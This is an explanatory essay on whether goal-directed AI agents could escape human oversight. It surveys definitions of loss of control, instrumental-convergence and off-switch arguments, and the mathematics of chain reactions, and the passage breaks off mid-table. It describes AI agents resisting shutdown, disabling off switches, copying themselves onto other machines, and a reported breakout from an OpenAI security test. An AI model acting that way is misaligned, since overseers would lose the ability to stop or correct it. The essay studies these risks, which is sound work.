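# Could goal-directed AI escape human oversight? The evidence, and the comparison with runaway physical processes

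## What is being asked, and where the comparison with runaway processes comes from

An AI agent is an AI model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software and run experiments, sometimes for hours without a person checking each step. Occasionally an agent does something nobody wanted. The question is whether the people responsible will notice and stop the agent in time.

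Researchers call AI's escape from human oversight "loss of control", and lawmakers have adopted the term. It appears in California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the incidents that AI developers should report, and in the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). People who worry about loss of control often compare it with a runaway process, whose output feeds its own growth until the fuel runs out or something stops it. Nuclear chain reactions, overheating chemical reactors and wildfires can all behave this way. None of these involves intelligence, whereas an AI agent can plan, and people disagree about whether that makes the comparison too mild or simply wrong.

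### Four claims that people run together

Somebody who warns that AI could "get away from us" may be making as many as four claims:

1. A system would act against oversight.
2. It could get outside oversight.
3. Once outside, it could persist or spread.
4. It would do so faster than people respond.

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. An agent runs software tests overnight on a company's rented server, and a timer is set to shut it down at midnight. At 11:50 the tests are unfinished, and an unfinished run counts as a failure, so the agent tries to postpone the shutdown. If its account lacks permission, the attempt fails and is logged, and the agent has acted against oversight without escaping it. If the account has permission and nobody reads the log, the agent escapes but does not persist, because it runs only on that server and the rental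 ends at six in the morning. If it also starts copies of itself on other machines in the company, it persists and spreads. But if a new copy appears only once a week and the finance department queries the bill on Friday, the engineers have plenty of time to find them all. The claim about speed is true only if the copies multiply overnight, before the engineers return to work.

Each claim can also be true without the one before it. A forgotten computing job, running on an account that nobody checks, is outside oversight even if it has never acted against anyone. A wildfire spreads and can outpace the people fighting it, though it has no tendency to resist them.

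So evidence for one of the claims may be of very little use in judging another. A laboratory test in which a model interferes with its own shutdown is relevant to whether systems would act against oversight, but it gives almost no information about how quickly copies could spread across real networks. We can learn a good deal about growth and reaction times from the physics of a chain reaction, but nothing about whether a planning system would try to stay switched on.

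### What counts as losing control

The word "agent" describes how a system runs, and an agent may or may not pursue a goal. A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome, and changes its actions when obstacles appear. The overnight tester qualifies because it changed course to get around the timer. An agent that copies the weather forecast into a spreadsheet, and stops with an error message when the website is down, hardly qualifies. The definition doesn't require feelings or wishes, so a chess program meets it.

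In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a somewhat narrower notion, in which an autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals and tries to achieve them, though these may be subgoals of goals that people gave it. A system can therefore fit the definition without being built to have ambitions of its own, because pursuing a human-given goal requires it to work out intermediate steps, some of which its designers may not have considered. When Bengio wrote the essay, he judged that language models had little or no agency, but he pointed to Auto-GPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, as a sign of how easily that could change. It has since changed, and the leading laboratories now sell agents as ordinary products.

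Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing and to correct or stop it in time. A system escapes oversight when it acts where its operators cannot see it or cannot stop it, even briefly. Loss of control is an escape that is extremely hard or impossible to reverse, though people ordinarily use the term more loosely. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The immediate consequences were limited, but observers called it the first real-world loss-of-control scenario, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Whether they were right depends on how loss of control is defined, and published definitions differ.

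Stix and colleagues searched the literature for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could use and found none. Some writers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than any human, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some write about losing control and others about losing oversight. The EU code allows that people might regain control, whereas the International AI Safety Report, a survey by a large international panel, includes only cases with no clear way to regain it. Definitions from other industries didn't help, since in car safety, for example, loss of control can mean a skid.

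They propose their own scale with two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on these axes, using economic damage as a stand-in for both, and drew three regions. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction. They warn that the boundaries are not exact. Economic damage is also a rough proxy for persistence, since a problem that does little economic damage can last for years.

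A different starting point appears in the work of Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before describing its loss. Their answer is that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
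- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including enough speed.
- The parts of their system must pull in compatible directions.

On this view, control is about what people can get done, and authority over a machine is at most a means to that. The example given is a farmer who has a good harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

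The two accounts classify the July incident differently. On the Apollo scale it looks like a deviation, the lowest level. On the other account, OpenAI did lose control at one level, because its staff set out to run a contained test and did not get one, while humanity as a whole lost nothing comparable. Chin and colleagues allow for this because they treat control as relative to who is meant to have it and over what. They also hold that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. An automated system that follows its instructions but mismanages a country's food deliveries would count, even though all four claims above would be false of it.

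The definition of loss of control also determines what could count as evidence. If the loss has to be total and permanent, nobody will be able to study one afterwards, and every argument about it must rest on indirect evidence. If any failure to achieve one's goals through a system counts, examples are common, and Chin and colleagues say that such cases have existed for a long time. But a long record of small failures is weak evidence that a large one is possible. Severity and persistence are more useful measures for judging whether people could stop a system in time. The broader definition is still a good reminder that people may be able to stop a system without getting what they wanted from it.

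### Wiener, Good and the language of explosions

The worry is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and would at some stage take control. Turing said little about how this would happen. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the first careful account of why people might fail to intervene.

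Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may understand a machine too late to correct it. He was disputing the opinion that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so that people can always correct its operation. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing, and human criticism then has no effect, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before the brakes do any good.

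He argued that human action depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine is not enough if people learn too late that they need to use it. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can no longer sense the body's position, and so cannot stand. With a fast enough machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

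The process does not need to be fast. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is instructed to maximise production, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped it. His information lagged too far behind production. Wiener thought that similar problems arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is slower.

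Wiener's argument involves no growth, since the factory makes bottles at a steady rate. It also hardly needs the machine to resist anyone, though Wiener came near that idea in a passage on slavery, where he observed that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He offered reasoning with illustrations, and his only real evidence was the checkers program, which showed unforeseen play in a harmless game. Still, the reasoning is hard to fault, and it applies to any system that acts faster than its supervisors learn what it is doing.

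I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing, introduced the idea of runaway growth. According to Muehlhauser, Good described the mechanism in 1959. He named it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

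Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though modern readers tend to meet this passage as a warning. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not develop that condition there. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge criticized this omission in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

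The argument also has a gap, because a machine that could design a better machine would not necessarily start an explosion. If each generation improved on the last by half the previous margin, improvement would continue forever but never total more than twice the first step. Good called the explosion unquestionable, but he gave no reason in the passage to expect that the gains would stay large enough to cause one.

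The word "explosion" is already a physical comparison, and writers have since added others. Nuclear fission became a common one, because in a chain reaction each event causes further events. Fire is another, and readers can understand it without knowing any physics. Natural disasters serve mostly as a measure of harm. Stix and colleagues, for example, set the top of their "deviation" category using a threshold from the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment, which also covers hurricanes and earthquakes.

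The reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started beneath a Chicago sports stand in December 1942 has become a stock example in discussions of AI risk. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells its story for readers worried about AI, and a reader's letter in The Washington Times used it in November 2025 as a warning about runaway AI. By September 2026, nuclear comparisons in general were familiar enough to draw a rebuttal, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which argued that they were misdirecting AI policy.

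### Spread and capability

"Runaway AI" can refer to growth in either of two quantities. One is the number or reach of agents, meaning how many copies are running, on how many machines, and with access to how much money and computing power. The other is capability, or how well the best AI systems perform. Wiener's delay between event and response is a problem for people facing either kind of growth, but Good wrote only about capability.

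Runaway capability is now usually called recursive self-improvement, but even the companies pursuing it disagree on what the term means. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that some apply it to any contribution by AI to improving AI, and others only to a process that runs with no people involved. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the reporters the process speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied in effect that a mild version has been going on for years, since researchers routinely use one generation of models to write code for the next. Both can be right, because the mild version involves feedback, which may or may not run away.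 Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical. He treats runaway self-improvement as a speculative idea and one of the promises of an investment boom, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to.

Good's intelligence explosion could happen without any AI escaping, inside a company's own data centres, with obedient models, the staff's full knowledge and the board's approval. People might still lose control of it because they could no longer judge the work they were approving. Runaway spread, by contrast, could happen without any AI improving. Copies of a mediocre agent could multiply across poorly defended machines, as a computer worm does. The remedies differ because slowing the growth in capability would require a company or government to halt research that it knows about and probably values, whereas stopping a spread would require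 somebody to find the copies.

Journalists and researchers do not always distinguish the two, though Scribner (2026) nearly does in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*. He writes that reaching recursive self-improvement would not be dangerous by itself, and that people fear it in combination with rogue agents and a lack of human control. He separately raises the concern that systems that copy themselves could undergo a kind of selection, in which those best at acquiring computing power and money grow fastest.

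The number of copies of an AI system and their capability could also increase each other. Bengio points out that an AI system can run on as many computers as it has access to, and that the copies can pool what each of them learns, which people cannot do, so more copies would mean faster learning. More capable systems would presumably also be better at getting access to more computers. But that link is a hypothesis about how copies would behave, and evidence that their number or capability is growing does not establish it.

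## Formal arguments on whether a planning system would resist being stopped

The overnight software tester did not need a survival instinct to try to postpone its own shutdown. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced system would try to protect itself unless its designers took special care to prevent this. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he points out that an unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that ranks possible futures by games won will rank being unplugged very low and look for ways to avoid it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the argument easily, while adults in his audiences have angrily disputed it.

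The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its general form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with other goals. Bostrom's thesis is that a few instrumental goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Applied to shutdown, and with the usually unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

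1. A system picks whichever available plan it expects to score highest on some measure of success.
2. On most such measures, it would score lower if somebody switched it off early.
3. It can predict that somebody may do so, and can find a plan that makes this less likely.
4. That plan costs less, on the same measure, than the shutdown would.
5. So the system will pick a plan that makes shutdown less likely.

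Premise 2 has obvious exceptions. A system that finishes its work at five loses nothing if someone switches it off at six. Premise 4 is easier to overlook. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably pursue, and that these can differ. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system with several goals might likewise lose more than it gains by resisting shutdown.

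### The off-switch game

If the argument is right, a designer might try to change the goal so that leaving the switch alone becomes the best plan. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this would succeed. In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how good or bad it would be for a particular person. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off. It chooses the option with the highest expected value for the person.

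Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving its off switch working, because in 40% of cases the person saves it from a loss of 10.

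Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. She allows a good action with probability 0.6 × 0.8, which adds 4.8 to the expected value of waiting, and allows a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2, which subtracts 0.8. Waiting is now worth 4, still more than acting at once. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, the person can only reduce the expected value by mistakenly blocking it. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and acting is worth 10, so the robot bypasses her.

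| Robot's belief about the action | Person's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Certain of +10 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

With equal stakes on both sides, as here, waiting beats acting exactly when the person's error rate is lower than the probability the robot gives to the action being bad. The robot therefore stops deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time once it is more than 80% confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also proved that if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad, waiting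 is optimal only if the person never errs.

Sometimes a robot should ignore the person. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But the robot calculates all these values from its own beliefs. If it is certain, it has no incentive to defer, even when it is mistaken and people badly need the switch.

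Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In the paper's simulations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more possible actions. The paper also acknowledges that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what people want, and then decide for itself.

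The off-switch game's biggest assumption is that the robot already aims to benefit the person. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't, so a person's decision to unplug it gives it no information about how to win more games. The game shows how to keep a well-meaning machine correctable, but not how to build one.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the theorem assumes that the agent has orderly preferences, plans by working backwards from the end, and does not mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button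 is pressed.

Thorstad replies that the theorem does not account for how a request to stop can change an agent's preferences. His dog, for example, prefers eating something foul to leaving it, but prefers dropping it once told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about the danger will take that evidence into account, as the robot in the off-switch game does. This answers Thornley only for agents that care what people want, and the off-switch game relies on the same assumption.

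Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they gain nothing by prolonging their operation. Cullen and colleagues have trained such agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins. Thorstad objects that such an agent picks at random between a short run and a long one even when the long run would let it do far more good. In his example, pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, but an indifferent agent often doesn't press it and misses the extra coins.

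### Counting possible goals

Premise 2 of the shutdown argument refers to "most" measures of success, but Omohundro's chess robot illustrates only one. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make "most" precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and study a system that always takes the route with the highest total reward, where later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the best total reward available from there, averaged over the reward functions the system might have.

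The central result of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares the options available from two states. If the futures available from the first state include a copy of those available from the second, with the states relabelled, then the first gives at least as much power as the second for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. A similar theorem shows that, under further conditions on which states each action leads to, moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal. In this model, shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so nearly any other state offers more options.

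In a small invented example, a system can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle permanently in one of two corners. These three resting places carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and nothing else affects the system's total. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the system does better by entering the room. If the room had nine corners, and all ten resting places had different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one tenth of the possible orders.

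The theorems are correct, but they need strong assumptions. The system must choose perfectly among known options, its goal must take the form of rewards attached to states, and shutdown must be a state it cannot leave. A later theorem by Turner and Tadepalli covers many imperfect ways of choosing, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that it describes tendencies across a space of possible goals and establishes nothing about any particular agent. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal systems would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

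One of Thorstad's two good objections to drawing practical conclusions from the counting is an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the system can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction were sound, designers could solve the problem by adding a Dreamland. If it isn't, because a capable system would see that all the sheep-counting amounts to the same thing, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, because the result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

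Thorstad's other objection is that a system acts on the goal it has, and its training may never have been likely to produce most of the shuffled goals. He would, for example, rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could list many crimes he might commit against her if he had different values, but a longer list would not make him more dangerous. Counting goals is informative only if training could easily have produced those goals.

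### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, could have any desires. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible ones and asks what she would rationally choose. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. In his example, being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

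For a single decision between two acts, he proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either. An agent might, after all, care about the acts themselves. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to interrupt the calculation to take over the world. If her only desire is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple decisions she is more likely than not to keep her present desires, since an agent with different desires would probably make choices that she now likes less. She also tends to choose paths that offer more choices later. If she can take one prize now or wait for a choice among many others, the first prize may beat any given alternative half the time, but it is unlikely to beat them all.

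Gallow shows that a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. He imagines that the agent Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it gives only weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

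Gallow's case is strongest against the broad claim that an agent with unknown goals will gather resources and eliminate people, and weaker against the narrower claim about shutdown. A system that is switched off makes no more choices, so the bias towards later choices favours avoiding shutdown in ordinary cases, where no roulette is involved. Gallow also accepts that an agent likely to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change them. Southan, Ward and Semler challenge even this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue anything it still wants.

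In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly answers both Gallow and Thorstad. He defines power by the range of gambles an agent can bring about, where a gamble is a set of probabilities over final outcomes. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the position with more gambles. With a little idealization, survival usually has this advantage over destruction, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its destruction, and it also has other options.

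Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the agent can care about. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, so surviving and doing nothing can be exactly as good as being destroyed. Gallow's agent might care how an outcome came about, in which case these are different futures and either could be better. Tarsney's comparison also leaves out anything the agent must do to survive. An agent that has to deceive its operators or risk discovery to survive faces a different choice, which again puts premise 4 in question.

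Tarsney describes the limits of his result. He proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. An agent that finds most outcomes excellent will want protection against the few bad ones, while one that finds most outcomes poor will want a chance at the few good ones. These are different kinds of power. His result predicts most about agents that could gain almost complete control, because nearly any goal would benefit from it. It predicts much less about an agent in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people have rivals.

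### What markets want from a goal-directed system

Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that consistently maximizes something. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions whether anybody will build one. She argues that "goal-directed" covers several properties, and that the argument for danger works only if they go together. Goal-directed systems range from a thermostat, which just turns on the heat, to an ideal maximizer, which takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goal. To keep your room at 68 degrees, such a maximizer might upgrade your house, pay for research and build a mining empire.

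Grace places "weak pseudo-agents" between the two. These make an outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. For example, one could build a house-tidying robot from a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules. It might tidy very reliably, but it would not tend to find strange new routes to a tidy house, and it would guard its off switch only if somebody had written a rule that led it to do so.

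Companies have a reason to want goal-directed systems, which save people the work of planning. But Grace points out that customers will also have a reason to avoid extreme maximizers if they cause unpleasant surprises. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace adds that an agent with short-term goals has little use for taking over the world. For example, a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend her time accumulating resources for better chess.

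Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. For shutdown, that version can rest on very modest assumptions. In Stuart Russell's example, as told in the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, a robot instructed only to fetch a cup of coffee disables its off switch so that nothing can stop it, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot only needs to look for ways around whatever stops it finishing its errand. It doesn't need long-term ambitions or a consistent ranking of every possible future.

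Similarly, Grace's chess player has no reason to gather resources but every reason to stop somebody from turning over the board. The ability to work around obstacles is much of what customers pay for in an agent that runs for hours, since an agent that gives up at the first error message needs somebody watching it. In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. The market for agents has grown since then, which makes that future less likely but hasn't shown that the agents are maximizers. The breakout from OpenAI's security test in July 2026 is a real case in which persistence mattered more than grand ambition.

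The argument from single-task persistence supports a narrower conclusion than Bostrom's. It gives a system a reason to resist interruption only until the task is finished, and a short task rarely requires spreading to other machines. It also assumes that the task is the system's only goal. Russell's robot would leave its off switch alone if it gave enough weight to doing what people ask, and developers try to train their models to give it that weight.

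### From an incentive to a trained model

All these arguments start from an assumed goal and derive which actions would serve it. They can show that a system with a particular goal, options and beliefs has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but not that training has produced such a system. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards and then test it to find out what it does, rather than specifying its goal as a theorist does in a game.

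Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to close this gap in 2023 with a theorem about trained agents, which Thorstad also examines. They assume that training fixes how an agent behaves in situations like those it has seen, but leaves open what it values elsewhere. They also assume that every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely. They place the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or continue into states it has never visited. For each reward function that favours shutdown, they construct an equally likely one that favours continuing by swapping the rewards of two states. This works if the agent gives distant rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. With enough unvisited states to swap, the chance that the agent accepts shutdown becomes very small.

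Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, and he is right that it is implausible for current models. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not be undecided about stealing an unattended albino snake, and language models also apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly. He takes seriously a related concern, that training may include too few shutdown requests for a model to learn how to respond to them, but the theorem does not address what is in the training data.

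Turner has also come to doubt the link between his theorems and trained models. According to *The Veto Variable*, he now argues that reward is not what trained systems optimize, and it remains an open empirical question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as something to avoid. Experiments in which models sometimes sabotage a shutdown script are better evidence on that question than the theorems.

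A system with an incentive to resist shutdown might still be unable to do so. The off-switch game gives the robot a move that bypasses the person, and Turner's model lets the system avoid shutdown in a single step. Real operators can restrict an agent's permissions, keep the switch on a separate machine and read the logs.

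## When growth outruns intervention: the mathematics of runaway processes

Reading an agent's logs helps only if somebody acts before the problem grows beyond what people can handle. The time available can partly be calculated, and physicists, chemists and fire crews have worked out much of the arithmetic for processes that have no goals. This arithmetic is no reason to expect an AI system to run away, but it shows which quantities would determine whether people could stop one in time.

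### Why behaviour changes at k = 1

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus usually releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by impurities, and some split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events each event causes, here the number of further fissions per fission. In the early 1940s nobody knew whether k could exceed 1 in a real pile of uranium, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) calls k "the key to the problem".

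Suppose k is 0.9994 in one pile and 1.0006 in another, a difference of about a tenth of one percent, and each pile starts with 1,000 fissions. After 1,000 generations, the first has about 550 fissions per generation and the second about 1,800. After 10,000 generations, the first has two or three and the second about 400,000. The change from one generation to the next varies smoothly as k passes 1, but because every generation multiplies the number of fissions by k, even a tiny difference in k eventually separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing.

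Because k is an average, a small process can also die out by chance. If each event causes 1.5 others on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution, a chain that starts from a single event still dies out about 42% of the time.

Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so a pile always contains some. If this source adds S neutrons per generation and k is below 1, the number of neutrons settles at S/(1 − k), according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training manual for reactor staff. If S is 100, the number settles at 1,000 when k is 0.9, 10,000 when k is 0.99, and 100,000 when k is 0.999, but it never settles when k is 1.

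This gave Enrico Fermi's team warning when they built Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, in 1942. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers, and every night they left an indium foil near the centre to measure the neutrons. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the counts per minute: 42 at 15 layers, 1,360 at 45, 4,400 at 51 and 12,400 at 54. The team plotted a ratio that would fall to zero as the count became infinite, worked out that k would reach 1 at about layer 56, and stopped at layer 57.

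The team needed those measurements because earlier experiments on the separate materials had slightly underestimated k. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the most cautious estimates had called for a pile a third taller. As a precaution, the team also kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in the growing pile and took them out once a day to check how close it was to going critical.

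### The neutrons that made the first reactor controllable

With all the cadmium removed, the finished pile had a k of about 1.0006, and Fermi reports that its intensity doubled about every minute. Popular accounts usually give two minutes, probably because Fermi also mentions a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. That term normally means the time to grow by a factor of 2.718, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* treats it as the doubling time. The two-minute figure could also reflect a slower rise during the first run, since the rate depended on the position of the last rod. With one rod only a centimetre beyond the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours.

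Even a one-minute doubling time is surprisingly long. The time a reaction takes to grow by a factor of 2.718, called its period, is roughly the time between generations divided by k − 1. The Canadian course slides *Changes in Reactor Power with time* give a neutron's lifetime as about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron behaved like that, the pile's period would have been 0.001/0.0006, or 1.7 seconds, and its doubling time about 1.2 seconds. In half a minute, its power would have grown by a factor of about 66 million. The lifetime depends on the reactor's materials, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* gives lifetimes a tenth to a hundredth as long for thermal reactors, which would make the growth even faster.

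A small number of late neutrons slowed the pile. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, emerge the instant a nucleus splits, but some of the fragments release another neutron seconds later. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes how Snell, Nedzel and Ibser measured these delayed neutrons in 1942. They used a cyclotron to bombard 106 pounds of uranium oxide with neutrons, switched it off, and counted the neutrons that kept coming. About 1% of all the neutrons were delayed, in groups with half-lives from 2.5 to 57 seconds. The modern figure for uranium-235 is 0.65%.

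The pile's k of 1.0006 includes the delayed neutrons. Without them it would have been about 0.994, so the prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction alone, and growth had to wait for the late ones. *Changes in Reactor Power with time* estimates the effect by averaging the two lifetimes:

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

That is 85 times the prompt lifetime, and it implies a doubling time of about 100 seconds for the Chicago pile. The U.S. Department of Energy's handbook has a better formula for the period, (β − ρ)/(λρ), where β is the delayed fraction of neutrons, ρ is (k − 1)/k, and λ is the rate at which the delayed neutrons emerge, about 0.1 per second when power is rising. For the pile, this gives a period of 0.0059/0.00006, or 98 seconds, and a doubling time of 68 seconds, close to what Fermi observed.

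The reactor's power took about a minute to double, so people could run it by hand. Fermi writes that an operator could hold the power steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two every so often. The first run lasted 28 minutes and reached about half a watt. According to Fermi's report, an automatic safety device ended the run, but in *The Curve is Exponential* he calls out the order to a colleague.

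The delayed neutrons protect people only up to a point. By the same formula, raising k to 1.004 cuts the doubling time to about 4 seconds. At about 1.0065, the reactor is prompt critical, meaning the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Power could then rise by several thousand percent in under a second, according to the handbook. A declassified Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, calls such a reaction explosive for this reason. So a uranium reactor has one threshold where growth begins and another, less than one percent higher, where growth becomes too fast for anyone to follow. More generally, a slow step limits the speed of a growing process only while the process needs that step to sustain itself.

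### Heat that outruns cooling

Chemical reactors can also run away. Around 1930, the Soviet chemist Nikolay Semenov explained why a warm mixture in a closed vessel may remain stable at one temperature and explode at a slightly higher one. Most reactions speed up steeply as they get hotter, so if a reaction gives off heat, its heat output grows roughly exponentially with temperature over a modest range. The heat lost through the walls rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between inside and outside.

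Imagine a stirred tank that produces 1 kilowatt of heat at the temperature of its surroundings, and whose heat output doubles with every 10 degrees above that. Strong cooling removes 0.20 kilowatts for each degree the tank is above its surroundings, and weak cooling removes 0.18.

| Degrees above surroundings | Heat produced (kW) | Heat removed, strong cooling (kW) | Heat removed, weak cooling (kW) |
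|---|---|---|---|
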